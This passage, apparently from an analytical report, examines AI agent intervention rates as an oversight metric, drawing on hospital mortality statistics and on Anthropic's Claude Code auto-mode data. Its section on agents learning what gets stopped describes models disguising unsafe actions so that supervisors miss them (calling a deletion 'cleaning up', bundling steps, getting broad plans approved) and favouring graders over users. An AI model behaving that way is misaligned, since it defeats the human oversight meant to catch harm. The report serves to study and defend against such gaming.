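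Statistical software may still produce an answer. If the reference rates come from the two deployments themselves, the expected rate is 1% for meetings and 6% for invoices, so both deployments get a ratio of exactly 1 however good or bad they are. With outside reference rates of 2% and 5%, the ratios would be 0.5 and 1.2. Each ratio would correctly compare that agent with others doing the same job, but neither would show which of the two agents would be better at either job.

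Grouping tasks by risk does not solve this either, even if meetings and invoices fall into the same risk band as other companies' tasks and no band is empty. If only one deployment pays invoices, the model's estimate of that task's risk comes from that deployment alone. If its agent is bad at paying invoices, the task will look risky, and the agent's high intervention rate will look normal for the band.

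Nicholl and colleagues distinguish categories that are empty by chance from those that are empty because of what an institution does. More data or broader categories can fill the first kind. For the second, they mention the view that comparing, say, a children's hospital with a general hospital is meaningless.

Most pairs of deployments will share some types of task. One measure of this overlap, tested by Evans and colleagues, adds up the smaller of the two deployments' shares in each category. It is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for mixes that don't overlap. X and Y share 30% in routine actions and 10% in consequential ones, so their overlap is 0.4. A high value does not make two SMRs comparable. Evans and colleagues found pairs of neonatal units with an overlap above 0.9 whose ratios differed by over 20% solely because of case mix. For direct standardisation, a low value is acceptable if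 each deployment has enough actions in every category, as X and Y do.

When two deployments share only some task categories, a fair comparison uses only those categories and states how much of each deployment's work they cover. If they cover 90% of one company's tasks but 20% of the other's, the result is weak evidence about most of the second company's work. A buyer who needs a fuller answer can give both agents the same set of tasks, with the same permissions and supervisors of similar experience.

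## Checking that a difference is real and tracks harm

Two deployments that do the same work under equally good supervisors will report slightly different intervention rates, because chance affects how many doubtful actions come up in a given month. Anyone comparing them needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. Even a larger gap might have nothing to do with harm, and hospital researchers have spent years testing whether their own adjusted figures track it.

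### League tables and funnel plots

Small organisations tend to fill both ends of a ranking. In 2007, the Daily Telegraph reported that George Eliot Hospital might be the most dangerous in England, because it had 43% more deaths than expected for its patients. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, pointed out that the hospital was also fairly small. Trusts with fewer than 65,000 admissions a year made up 45% of the 152 English hospital trusts in the figures, but 13 of the 20 listed as best or worst. None of the 27 largest was on either list. A few extra deaths change a small hospital's rate much more than a large one's, so small hospitals have more extreme rates even when their care is average. Many trusts, including several large ones, still had more deaths than chance could easily account for.

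A funnel plot allows for size. Each deployment is a dot, with its number of actions on the horizontal axis and its intervention rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the average rate, and curves above and below it mark the range that chance would usually produce. The curves start far apart and move closer together as the number of actions grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. For an average rate $p$ and $n$ actions, the limits are approximately:

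$$p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $z$ = 1.96, the limits contain about 95% of the deployments that differ from the average only by chance. With $z$ = 3.09, they contain 99.8%. At an average rate of 2%, the limits are:

| Actions | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8% to 3.2% | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.9% to 2.1% | 1.8% to 2.2% |

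A rate of 3% could easily arise by chance in 500 actions, but almost never in 50,000. The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed funnel plots as an alternative to league tables, and *Benchmarking survival outcomes* describes them as the standard way to evaluate quality of care.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* that a result outside the 95% limits is a reason to alert the hospital, while a result outside the 99.8% limits might start a formal review. If a regulator compares 40 equally good deployments, it should expect about two to fall outside the 95% limits, but it should expect one outside the 99.8% limits only about once in twelve such comparisons.

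Ranking hides this uncertainty. New York State publishes death rates for named heart surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) simulated the ranks that chance could have given 17 of these surgeons, whose adjusted rates ran from 1.04% to 5.45%. They could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half of the list. In one year, 46% of the state's ranked surgeons moved from one half to the other. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter argued that such movement is inevitable when people with similar results are ranked, though critics blamed poor risk adjustment. Similarly, a deployment at the bottom of a table will probably look better next year even if nobody changes anything, an effect called regression to the mean.

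### Actions that come in sessions

The limits in the table assume that each action is independent of the others, which is seldom true of actions in the same session. They have the same user and the same task, and an agent that has misunderstood a request may need stopping several times in a row. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if actions in the same session are no more alike than actions in different sessions, and 1 if every action in a session has the same outcome. With sessions of $m$ actions each, $n$ actions provide only as much information as this number of independent ones:

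$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 50,000 actions come in sessions of 50 and the correlation between actions in the same session is 0.1, dividing by 5.9 gives an effective sample of about 8,500. The 95% limits for a 2% intervention rate widen from 1.9–2.1% to 1.7–2.3%. Longer sessions shrink the effective sample further. The same 50,000 actions in 100 sessions of 500 would be equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent ones, so a large count of actions can be misleading for agents that work for hours at a time. Sessions under the same supervisor are also likely to be similar, so a company with three supervisors has little evidence of how a fourth would behave.

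A funnel plot compares each deployment with the average, so it doesn't establish which of two deployments has the lower rate. Suppose two deployments have 50,000 actions each, in sessions like these, and rates of 1.75% and 2.25%. Both rates are inside the limits of 1.7% and 2.3%, but they differ by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the difference is probably real. Conversely, a deployment outside the limits may not differ significantly from one just inside them. A buyer choosing between two agents should therefore calculate the confidence interval for the difference between their rates.

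### Variation that chance does not explain

Even with the right sample size, more deployments will usually fall outside the limits than expected by chance, because no adjustment for case mix is perfect. This is called overdispersion. Pavlou and colleagues examined deaths after 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals in England and Wales, and found more than four times as much variance between hospitals as expected under the basic funnel plot. Several hospitals fell outside that plot's limits, but only two did after the researchers made the limits about twice as wide to allow for the extra variation. They also tried two other methods of allowing for it. Three hospitals were unusual under at least one of the three methods, but only one was unusual under all three.

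One way to make the correction is to assume that true rates vary somewhat even among acceptable hospitals. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research (REF), describes how the limits then stop narrowing once a hospital is large enough. This prevents a regulator from pursuing large deployments over trivial differences, but it treats all the unexplained variation as normal. If half the companies in an industry had inattentive supervisors, the limits would widen until that looked ordinary. Pavlou and colleagues warn that even a few extreme hospitals can inflate the estimated variation so much that they no longer stand out.

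A related method, shrinkage, gives a better estimate of a small deployment's true rate by moving its reported rate towards the average:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own rate} + (1-w) \times \text{average rate}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates between deployments, and $s$ is the standard deviation of this deployment's rate due to chance. Suppose the average rate is 2% and $\tau$ is 0.5 percentage points. If a deployment's observed rate is 4% from 500 independent actions, $w$ is 0.39 and the estimate is 2.8%. If the observed rate is 4% from an effective sample of 8,500, $w$ is 0.92 and the estimate is 3.8%.

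The weight $w$ is also the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences, which Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) call reliability in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*. In this example, a ranking of deployments with 500 actions each would be mostly noise.

Shrinkage makes conclusions more cautious. Three of the 17 New York surgeons had rates that differed significantly from the state average, but only one did after shrinkage. But it also makes a small deployment with a serious problem look nearly normal. The method assumes that deployments broadly resemble one another, which may be wrong for a new kind of agent. A report should therefore give the original rate and the number of actions next to the shrunken estimate.

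### When no harm has happened yet

An insurer may find no serious harm on a deployment's record, but the risk may still be above zero. If each action has a chance $h$ of causing harm, the probability of $n$ harmless actions in a row is $(1-h)^n$. This falls to 5% when $h$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is the highest risk that is reasonably consistent with a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

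After 10,000 independent actions without harm, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 independent actions without harm. Clustering raises both the upper limit and the number of actions needed. With an effective sample of 8,500, the 50,000 actions described above would put the upper limit at about 3.5 in 10,000, compared with 0.6 in 10,000 if they were independent. These limits also assume that someone would have noticed any harm. If only half of harmful actions are noticed, the limit doubles.

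### Death ratios and avoidable deaths

The obvious way to test hospitals' adjusted death rates is to check whether they are higher where more patients die because of poor care. In 2013 an official review of 14 English hospital trusts, chosen for their high mortality ratios, recommended studying this.

In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) drew 100 deaths at random from each of 34 hospital trusts. Experienced doctors read the records of all 3,400 and judged 123 deaths (3.6%) avoidable, meaning that better care had a more than 50% chance of preventing them. The researchers then compared each trust's share of avoidable deaths with England's two standard mortality ratios. For both ratios, a value 10 points higher went with a share only 0.3 percentage points higher. Neither result was statistically significant,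 with 95% confidence intervals of −0.2 to 0.7 percentage points for one ratio and −0.3 to 1.0 for the other.

These results do not rule out a modest link. An increase of 0.7 percentage points on an average of 3.6% would mean about a fifth more avoidable deaths. The study measured the share of deaths that were avoidable, not the number of avoidable deaths per patient. If two hospitals have the same share but one has 10% more deaths than expected, that hospital has about 10% more avoidable deaths.

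The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. When two doctors independently reviewed the same 486 cases, their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If reviewers miss some avoidable deaths and wrongly count some unavoidable ones, real differences between hospitals will look smaller, just as inattentive supervisors make agents look alike. A bias in the other direction was also possible, because reviewers could easily have looked up a trust's mortality ratio and might have judged its care more harshly if the ratio was high. Hogan and colleagues conclude that praising or condemning a trust on the basis of either measure could mislead the public. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim that there is no link between the two measures.

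A model built from published estimates also suggests that the link is weak. *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality* (Girling, Hofer and colleagues, 2012) assumes that 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, and that the rate of preventable deaths varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 40% of its average. This variation alone would give total death rates a standard deviation of about 2.4% of their average (0.06 × 40%). After adjustment for case mix, the standard deviation of total death rates is about 8.9%. Shares of variation depend on the squares of these numbers, so preventable deaths explain at most (2.4/8.9)², or about 7%, of the variation in adjusted death rates.

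Suppose a regulator investigates the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest ratios. According to the model, no more than 9% of them will be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths, so at least 91% will be false alarms. If 15% of deaths were preventable, the 9% could rise to 30%, but preventable deaths seem unlikely to be that common. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* found that 8.4% of deaths at one hospital were "possibly preventable" and that error-free care would have prevented only some of those.

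The equivalent figure for an agent is the share of interventions that stopped something unsafe. It was 62% in the earlier example of deployment A, so the intervention rate could be far more informative about danger than a hospital's death rate is. The share may be much lower in practice, and a company can estimate it by reviewing a sample of its interventions.

### Using the rate as a prompt for inquiry

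The review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* found 36 studies with 51 comparisons between hospitals' death rates and their quality of care. Better care was associated with lower risk-adjusted death rates in 26 comparisons and higher rates in 9, and there was no relationship in the other 16. If there were no real link, the two directions should be about equally common, so 26 against 9 suggests a weak link. But three of the 26 depended on a single unusual hospital, and researchers may be more likely to publish the expected result.

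People who defend mortality ratios mostly accept that they measure quality poorly, but argue that a high ratio is still a good reason to look more closely, as at Mid Staffordshire. Figures from Girling and colleagues give this argument some support. A hospital picked at random has a 2.5% chance of being among the worst 2.5%, while a hospital with an extreme ratio could have a chance as high as 9%. Using the ratio would therefore be up to 3.6 times better at finding the worst hospitals than picking at random. However, an inspector who relied on it would still miss at least 91% of them.

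The review also describes an earlier model that made the task easier. The model assumed that a tenth of hospitals were poor and that 25% of deaths at these hospitals were preventable, compared with 5% elsewhere. High death rates still identified only 35% of the poor hospitals, and about half of the hospitals identified as poor were acceptable.

Lilford and Pronovost object to using ratios to prompt investigations because a public investigation is itself a punishment, though they call the argument for doing so "seductive" and, at one level, correct. Mid Staffordshire went through an investigation by the regulator, two government reviews and an independent inquiry, although its results in the national survey of patients were not unusual. Lilford and Pronovost would prefer to check care directly, for example by auditing whether patients receive drugs to prevent clots before a hip replacement.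 A hospital can also learn from such an audit what to fix, which it can't learn from a death rate. Hogan and colleagues add that nobody should use the ratios even as a "smoke alarm" until someone has tested how well they work as one.

Treating a difference in intervention rates as a reason to look more closely is easier to defend with agents, because looking takes much less effort. A reviewer could read a hundred stopped actions and a hundred allowed ones without a public inquiry.

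### What incident reports depend on

Incident reports resemble interventions more closely than deaths do, because reports and interventions both require a person to notice a problem and act on it. Staff in England's health service report patient safety incidents to a national database, and regulators have used the number of reports to judge how safe hospitals are.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns et al., 2015) examined nearly 400,000 reports from 2011. The typical hospital trust had about 6 reports per 100 admissions. A trust's reporting rate had almost no correlation with its adjusted death rate (−0.01). The reporting rate was higher where more staff said their trust encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where more said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). It was not significantly correlated with the share of staff who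 had seen an incident in the past month (0.09).

The lack of a link with deaths is weak evidence, because the adjusted death rate is a doubtful measure of safety. The correlations with the survey answers are also small. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts, and the researchers tested many questions, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. An earlier study that Howell and colleagues cite provides stronger evidence. It compared reports with patients' records and found that the system captured only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. If so, the number of reported harmful errors could rise many times over without any change in care. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

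The same influences are likely to affect people who supervise agents. A company that thanks staff for refusing doubtful requests will probably have a higher intervention rate than one that blames them for delays, even if both use the same agent for the same work.

### Harm in flagged Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's August 2026 article on auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automatic checker, provides some direct evidence on harm. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the agent's actions from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

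Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval was also higher at every other severity Anthropic tested, even though its users see many more prompts and so have more chances to intervene. If this difference holds for all sessions, anyone who treats a higher intervention rate as a sign of safety would rank the two modes wrongly.

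The comparison has several weaknesses. The most important is that it covers only flagged sessions, so the result depends on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Anthropic does not give those numbers. The following invented figures produce exactly the published percentages:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
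| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

In this example, a smaller share of flagged sessions are harmful in auto mode, but auto mode has slightly more harm overall. This could happen if the safety systems flagged many auto mode sessions in which the checker had blocked an action before it did any damage. Auto mode's true advantage might equally be larger than it is in the published figures.

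Without session counts, readers also can't calculate the uncertainty. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, the difference of 3.9 percentage points would have a confidence interval from about 2 to 6 points, but with 100 in each, chance alone could explain the difference.

Users also chose their own mode, and their reasons may be related to the risk. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow this advice will use manual approval for the work where severe damage is most likely, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode allows longer sessions, which have more opportunities for harm, and this would make auto mode look worse.

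Two smaller problems are that the data come only from accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use them, and that a model did the grading. The article does not report how often human experts agreed with the model, or whether the model could identify which mode a session had used.

"Manual approval" also covers many actions that no human reviewed, because many users have saved rules that let almost any command run without a prompt. Auto mode sets those rules aside. Comparing auto mode with manual approval as people use it is relevant to choosing a default setting, but it doesn't show how a team that reads every prompt would do.

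The result is consistent with Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which the checker caught far more than the testers did. Together, the two findings make it plausible that auto mode prevents more harm than typical manual approval, but they don't show how much more. The flagged sessions alone would be weak evidence.

### What a validation study would need

To test whether intervention rates track harm, researchers would have to measure both in many deployments. The number of deployments matters more than the number of actions, because a million actions from five deployments still give only five data points. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 deployments, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Measurement error would raise both numbers. All the deployments would need to count the same events and divide by the same measure of exposure.

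The measure of harm must not depend on the supervisors, because the study would then miss any problem they missed. Researchers could have experts review random samples of allowed actions, taking only one from each session to avoid clustering. They could also search for restored backups, refunds and customer complaints over a fixed period after each action. To distinguish an escaped-action rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8% with 80% probability, reviewers would have to read about 5,800 actions from each deployment. For 85 deployments, this comes to almost half a million reviews, so a model would probably have to do most of them, and experts would have to measure its error rates separately in each deployment.

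The British government planned to rank about 160 English hospitals by avoidable deaths, using 2,000 reviewed deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos argue that this sample is too small, because if 5% of those deaths were avoidable, there would be an average of fewer than one per hospital. They also criticise the rule that counts a death as avoidable only if the reviewer puts the chance above 50%. A hundred deaths that each had a 20% chance of being avoidable would represent about 20 avoidable deaths, but the rule would count none. Reviewers of agents' actions should therefore record a probability for each action instead of a yes or no, and researchers should average those probabilities.

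Reviewers should not know a deployment's intervention rate, which company it belongs to or whether a supervisor stopped the action. Several people should judge the difficult cases independently. Hogan and colleagues cite evidence that judgements about medical records become highly reliable only with five or more reviewers per record.

The study would also have to estimate each deployment's catch rate and false-stop rate. Deployments with higher intervention rates have more escaped actions when the deployments differ mainly in their agents, but fewer when they differ mainly in their supervisors. If researchers combined both kinds of deployments, they might find no correlation even though the intervention rate was informative within each group, so they should compare deployments with similar supervision.

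Researchers should publish their analysis plan before they see the results, then test any relationship they find on deployments they didn't use to find it. If they want to use the intervention rate as a warning signal, they should report how many of the worst deployments it identifies and how many of its warnings are false, for both unusually low and unusually high rates.

Comparing deployments can show whether the intervention rate predicts harm, but not whether a particular kind of supervision prevents it. To test that, a company could randomly assign sessions to manual approval or automatic checking and have reviewers examine random samples from both groups, including sessions no system had flagged. Neither users' choice of mode nor the flagging could then distort the comparison. The company could block the most dangerous actions in both groups.

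## What happens when the rate becomes a target

Even an intervention rate that tracked harm in a careful study could stop tracking it once companies benefited from a low rate. A low rate might help a company win a contract, reduce its insurance premium or remove a human check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. If that data includes the intervention rate, a company can gain more freedom for its agent by lowering the rate, whether or not the agent becomes safer.

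Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that it also applies to measures of how well people oversee agents. People game a measure when they improve the figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. Hospitals can game a death rate by choosing easier cases, relabelling cases, moving events outside the count or discouraging staff from finding problems. Companies that use agents could do the same with an intervention rate.

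### Choosing easier cases

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. In 1992 it began publishing the rates for named surgeons described earlier. Surgeons may know that some patients are sicker than the state's data indicate, and they could improve even a risk-adjusted rate by turning those patients away.

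Many surgeons said that the reports influenced which patients they accepted. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked New York heart surgeons about two equally risky patients. One needed a bypass, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, an operation the state did not report on. Of the surgeons surveyed, 66% said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient, though the comparison is imperfect because an acute tear is also more urgent. In another survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that public reports had led them to accept only healthier bypass candidates.

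Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether surgeons' behavior had really changed. They compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published similar reports from November 1992, with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. Judged by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly turn away, did not become healthier, so a general improvement in health doesn't explain the change.

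Surgeons in the two states performed more bypasses after heart attacks, but only on healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Deaths in this group may also have risen, but only one of two versions of the analysis found a significant increase. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

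Yet deaths after bypass surgery in New York also fell. Leivaditis and colleagues report that the risk-adjusted rate dropped by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%, and that both the best and worst performers improved. A drop of about 5% in patients' average illness seems too small to account for this, so much of the improvement was probably real. It's less clear that publication caused it. Deaths fell no faster in Cleveland, which also published hospital results, than in the rest of the state, according to *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*.

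Surgeons may have become better at bypass operations while some patients who needed one went without. The published rate covers only patients who had the operation, so it could not show whether others went without.

Some of the selection may also have helped patients. In New York and Pennsylvania, the average severity of illness among bypass patients fell by more than a tenth at ordinary hospitals but stayed about the same at teaching hospitals. If teaching hospitals are better at difficult operations, the sickest patients who did get surgery more often had it at hospitals better able to treat them.

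A company could lower its intervention rate by giving its agent's hardest tasks to human staff. Suppose an agent handles 200 payments, and supervisors step in on 5 of the 100 with tidy paperwork and 25 of the 100 with messy paperwork, a rate of 15%. If the company sends the messy ones to its accounts team, the rate falls to 5%. Adjusting for the type of task doesn't correct for this, because the log records all of them as payments. This is an inference from what surgeons did, not a documented practice among companies that use agents.

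Keeping an agent away from work it does badly is often sensible, so the company may have done nothing wrong. But the rate would mislead a buyer who plans to give the agent messy payments. The company should report every task that arrived, including those it sent elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues similarly followed all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery.

### Relabelling cases

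For years, England's hospital standardised mortality ratio adjusted for palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of seriously ill and often dying patients. Labelling a patient as palliative raised the hospital's expected deaths. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths and 80 expected deaths, for a ratio of 125. If staff label 40 patients as palliative, and the label raises each one's expected risk of death from 30% to 80%, expected deaths rise by 20 and the ratio falls to 100 without any change in the patients' care.

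Deaths with the palliative code rose from under 400 a month in 2004 to 1,800 a month in 2009, according to figures quoted by Straight Statistics. The London Review of Books' *Rigging the death rate* describes two extreme cases. At the Medway trust, whose consultants had told it that it was underusing the code, the share of deaths with the code went from zero to 40% in three months. At Mid Staffordshire the share went from zero to 34% in less than a year, and the trust's ratio fell below 100 for the first time since 1997. Hawkes (2010), in *Patient coding and the ratings game*, notes that a 2009 guide based partly on such ratios rated Mid Staffordshire the ninth safest trust in England, while the regulator called it "appalling".

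Brian Jarman, who helped develop the ratio, suspected Mid Staffordshire of trying to rig it. The public inquiry found no evidence of a deliberate attempt and considered other explanations, including a new coding manager and a change in official guidance. The change in recording coincided suspiciously with the announcement of the regulator's investigation. But the earlier figure of zero was very unlikely to be right for a general hospital, so better recording probably explains at least some of the rise.

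Canada's hospital mortality ratio leaves out patients whose main diagnosis is palliative care, and officials first published hospitals' results in 2007. *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010* (Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox, 2012) examined 12.6 million hospital discharges. Between 2004–06 and 2008–10, the average ratio fell by 8.55 points, while palliative cases rose to about 50% more than expected for the patients' characteristics. When the researchers included the palliative patients, the ratio fell by at most 6.35 points, and under some assumptions it rose slightly. They estimate that labelling more patients as palliative explains at least a quarter of the fall.

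The researchers could not tell how much of the extra labelling was gaming, because Canada had issued new guidance on palliative coding in 2006. Their data suggest that publication was not the main cause. At hospitals with published ratios, the share of patients with a palliative code rose from 1.67% to 3.40%, but at the others it rose nearly as much, from 1.78% to 3.18%. If the first group would otherwise have followed the same trend as the second, publication caused only about a fifth of its increase. The comparison is rough because the hospitals without published ratios were smaller.

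Changing the records after a bad result does not always improve a hospital's figures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* examined English hospital trusts that received an alert about deaths from heart attacks or sepsis. Most then changed some of their data, which raised their calculated relative risk of death by 1% to 5% on average.

A company can lower its agent's ratio of actual to expected interventions by labeling more of the agent's work as high-risk, which raises the expected number. Suppose the reference rates are 1% for routine actions and 10% for high-risk ones. An agent with 950 routine actions, 50 high-risk ones and 29 interventions has a ratio of 2, because the expected number is 14.5. If the company relabels 150 routine actions as high-risk, the expected number rises to 28 and the ratio falls to 1.04. Nobody has documented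 this with agents, but it would be easy wherever the company that benefits from the labels also assigns them.

### Moving events outside the count

England's official indicator, the *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), Deaths associated with hospitalisation* (2025), includes deaths within 30 days of discharge, so a hospital gains little by moving dying patients to a hospice. But any time limit creates another way to game the count. If the count covers only the 30 days after an operation, a hospital could keep a dying patient on life support until day 31.

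Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, looked for this in 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 American hospitals. They compared death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35 and found no hospital with a significant increase. However, their test may have been unable to detect one. Because they were testing so many hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less. Their description suggests that they compared five daily rates with five others. If so, the smallest p-value the test can produce is about 0.008, even when every rate after day 30 is higher than every rate before it.

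The survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence. It has no visible drop around day 30, which makes widespread delay unlikely but doesn't rule it out at a few hospitals. The data also omit deaths after a patient left the hospital.

Clearer evidence of hospitals working to a time limit comes from English emergency departments, which had a maximum wait target of four hours. At Stafford Hospital, waiting times for admitted patients peaked sharply at 3 hours 50 minutes. The London Review of Books attributes the peak to staff hurriedly admitting patients to meet the target, and adds that many other hospitals' data would have a similar peak. An auditor could look for the same pattern in an agent's logs. If a company reports the changes that staff undo within seven days, a cluster of reversals on day eight would be suspicious.

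Events can also drop out of the count because of ordinary administrative changes. English hospitals are moving same-day emergency care records from the inpatient data to a separate dataset. This could change death ratios and readmission figures even if no hospital had tried to improve them, so Telstra Health UK recalculated hospital indicators without these patients.

Moving events outside the count is already common with agents, although there is no evidence that companies do it to improve a figure. Approving a type of action in advance lowers the human intervention rate without changing what the agent proposes, and so does installing an automatic checker. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had approved a type of action in advance by June 2026. A company under pressure to report a low rate would have an extra reason to use both methods.

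### Discouraging detection

Hospital staff can also keep figures low by failing to look for problems, or by ignoring colleagues who find them. In the early 1990s, Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, became worried about deaths after heart surgery on small children. Colleagues encouraged him to drop the matter, but he kept collecting data. A later inquiry found that between 1991 and 1995, Bristol's death rate for open-heart operations on babies under one was about double that of other centres.

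Bristol is an example of discouraged detection, but probably not of gaming a target, because hospitals there did not yet face published rankings. The earlier findings on blood clots and incident reports are closer to what happens when a rate is measured. Hospitals that scan fewer patients record fewer clots, and trusts where more staff say they are punished over incidents report slightly fewer incidents. Neither finding proves that managers suppressed detection to look better.

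A manager who wanted fewer interventions could give supervisors more requests per hour, ask them to justify every refusal, or count refusals against them in a performance review. Critics of California's reports had similar worries about test drivers. Rushed supervisors would probably miss more problems, and the rate would fall as a result. Having to justify refusals might improve supervision, though, if it made people think harder about doubtful cases. These are also inferences, because no published study has measured how such pressure affects people who supervise agents.

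### When the agent learns what gets stopped

Unlike a patient, an AI model can in effect be trained to avoid being counted. A developer might reward a model for finishing tasks without interruption, or test several versions and release the one with the fewest interventions. Either method favours agents that do fewer unsafe things, but also agents whose unsafe actions look acceptable to the supervisor, because both kinds get stopped less often.

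Deployment A from the earlier example can reach nearly the same lower rate in three ways:

| | Original | Fewer unsafe actions | Unsafe actions harder to spot | Acceptable actions better explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-action rate | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| False-stop rate | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Intervention rate | 2.58% | 1.79% | 1.78% | 1.80% |
| Escaped-action rate | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

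A developer who selected for a low intervention rate would score the three changes almost equally, although one halves the number of unsafe actions that get through and another triples it. Without intending any deception, the agent might describe a deletion as "cleaning up", put several steps into one script, or ask for approval of a broad plan and leave out the details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single step.

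There is some evidence that training can push models this way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it according to a score. As training continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users had asked for. A supervisor's decision to stop or allow an action could also serve as a grade, although that work does not appear to have tested this.

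### How well the defences work

An outside audit of a random sample is the strongest defence, because it doesn't rely on the company's labels or its supervisors' decisions. The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample from everything the agent did, including actions that ran without a prompt and actions a checker reviewed. The sample should also include tasks the company sent elsewhere.

Estimating how many unsafe actions escape takes thousands of reviews, but large-scale gaming is much easier to detect. In the relabelling example, the company relabelled 150 of 1,000 actions. A random sample of 50 would contain seven or eight of these on average, and has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of containing none.

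Wrong labels are hard for an auditor to recognise when the category is vague. English hospitals face yearly audits of their data, but whether to code a patient as receiving palliative care remained a matter of judgement. Auditing the log alone also can't reveal actions that were never logged, so auditors should compare the log with an independent record, such as a bank's list of payments.

Publishing the catch rate next to the intervention rate makes it harder to benefit from hurrying supervisors or training an agent to look acceptable. *CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, pairs the share of steps at which an automatic diagnostic model intervenes (lower is better) with a measure of how well the system chooses the right response to harmful steps. A system that never intervened would get a perfect score if only the first measure were used.

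The catch rate can become a target too. A company that runs its own seeded tests could plant only obviously unsafe actions or warn its supervisors before a test. The auditor should therefore choose and plant the unsafe actions, and also publish the false-stop rate. If an agent has learned to make its unsafe actions look acceptable, the planted actions need to look equally acceptable, or the test will overstate the catch rate.

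Fixed definitions prevent a company from changing what it counts when the result is bad. They work best when they leave out anything the company can easily relabel. England's official hospital mortality indicator does not adjust for palliative care, because hospital trusts record it so differently. *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2025) reports each trust's share of palliative patients separately so that readers can consider it. Telstra Health (2024), which produces the older mortality ratio, also removed palliative care from its model in 2024.

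This made the ratio harder to game, but Telstra found in its own tests that the model for every diagnosis group predicted deaths less well without the palliative label. A hospital that really does care for many dying patients will now look worse. Telstra Health UK reported that the new version, which included other changes too, moved nearly a third of trusts into a different performance band. An independent reviewer commissioned by the company advised that dropping the label was fairer overall. For agents, the equivalent would be to ignore a company's "high risk" labels when calculating expected interventions, and to publish the share of actions with that label separately.

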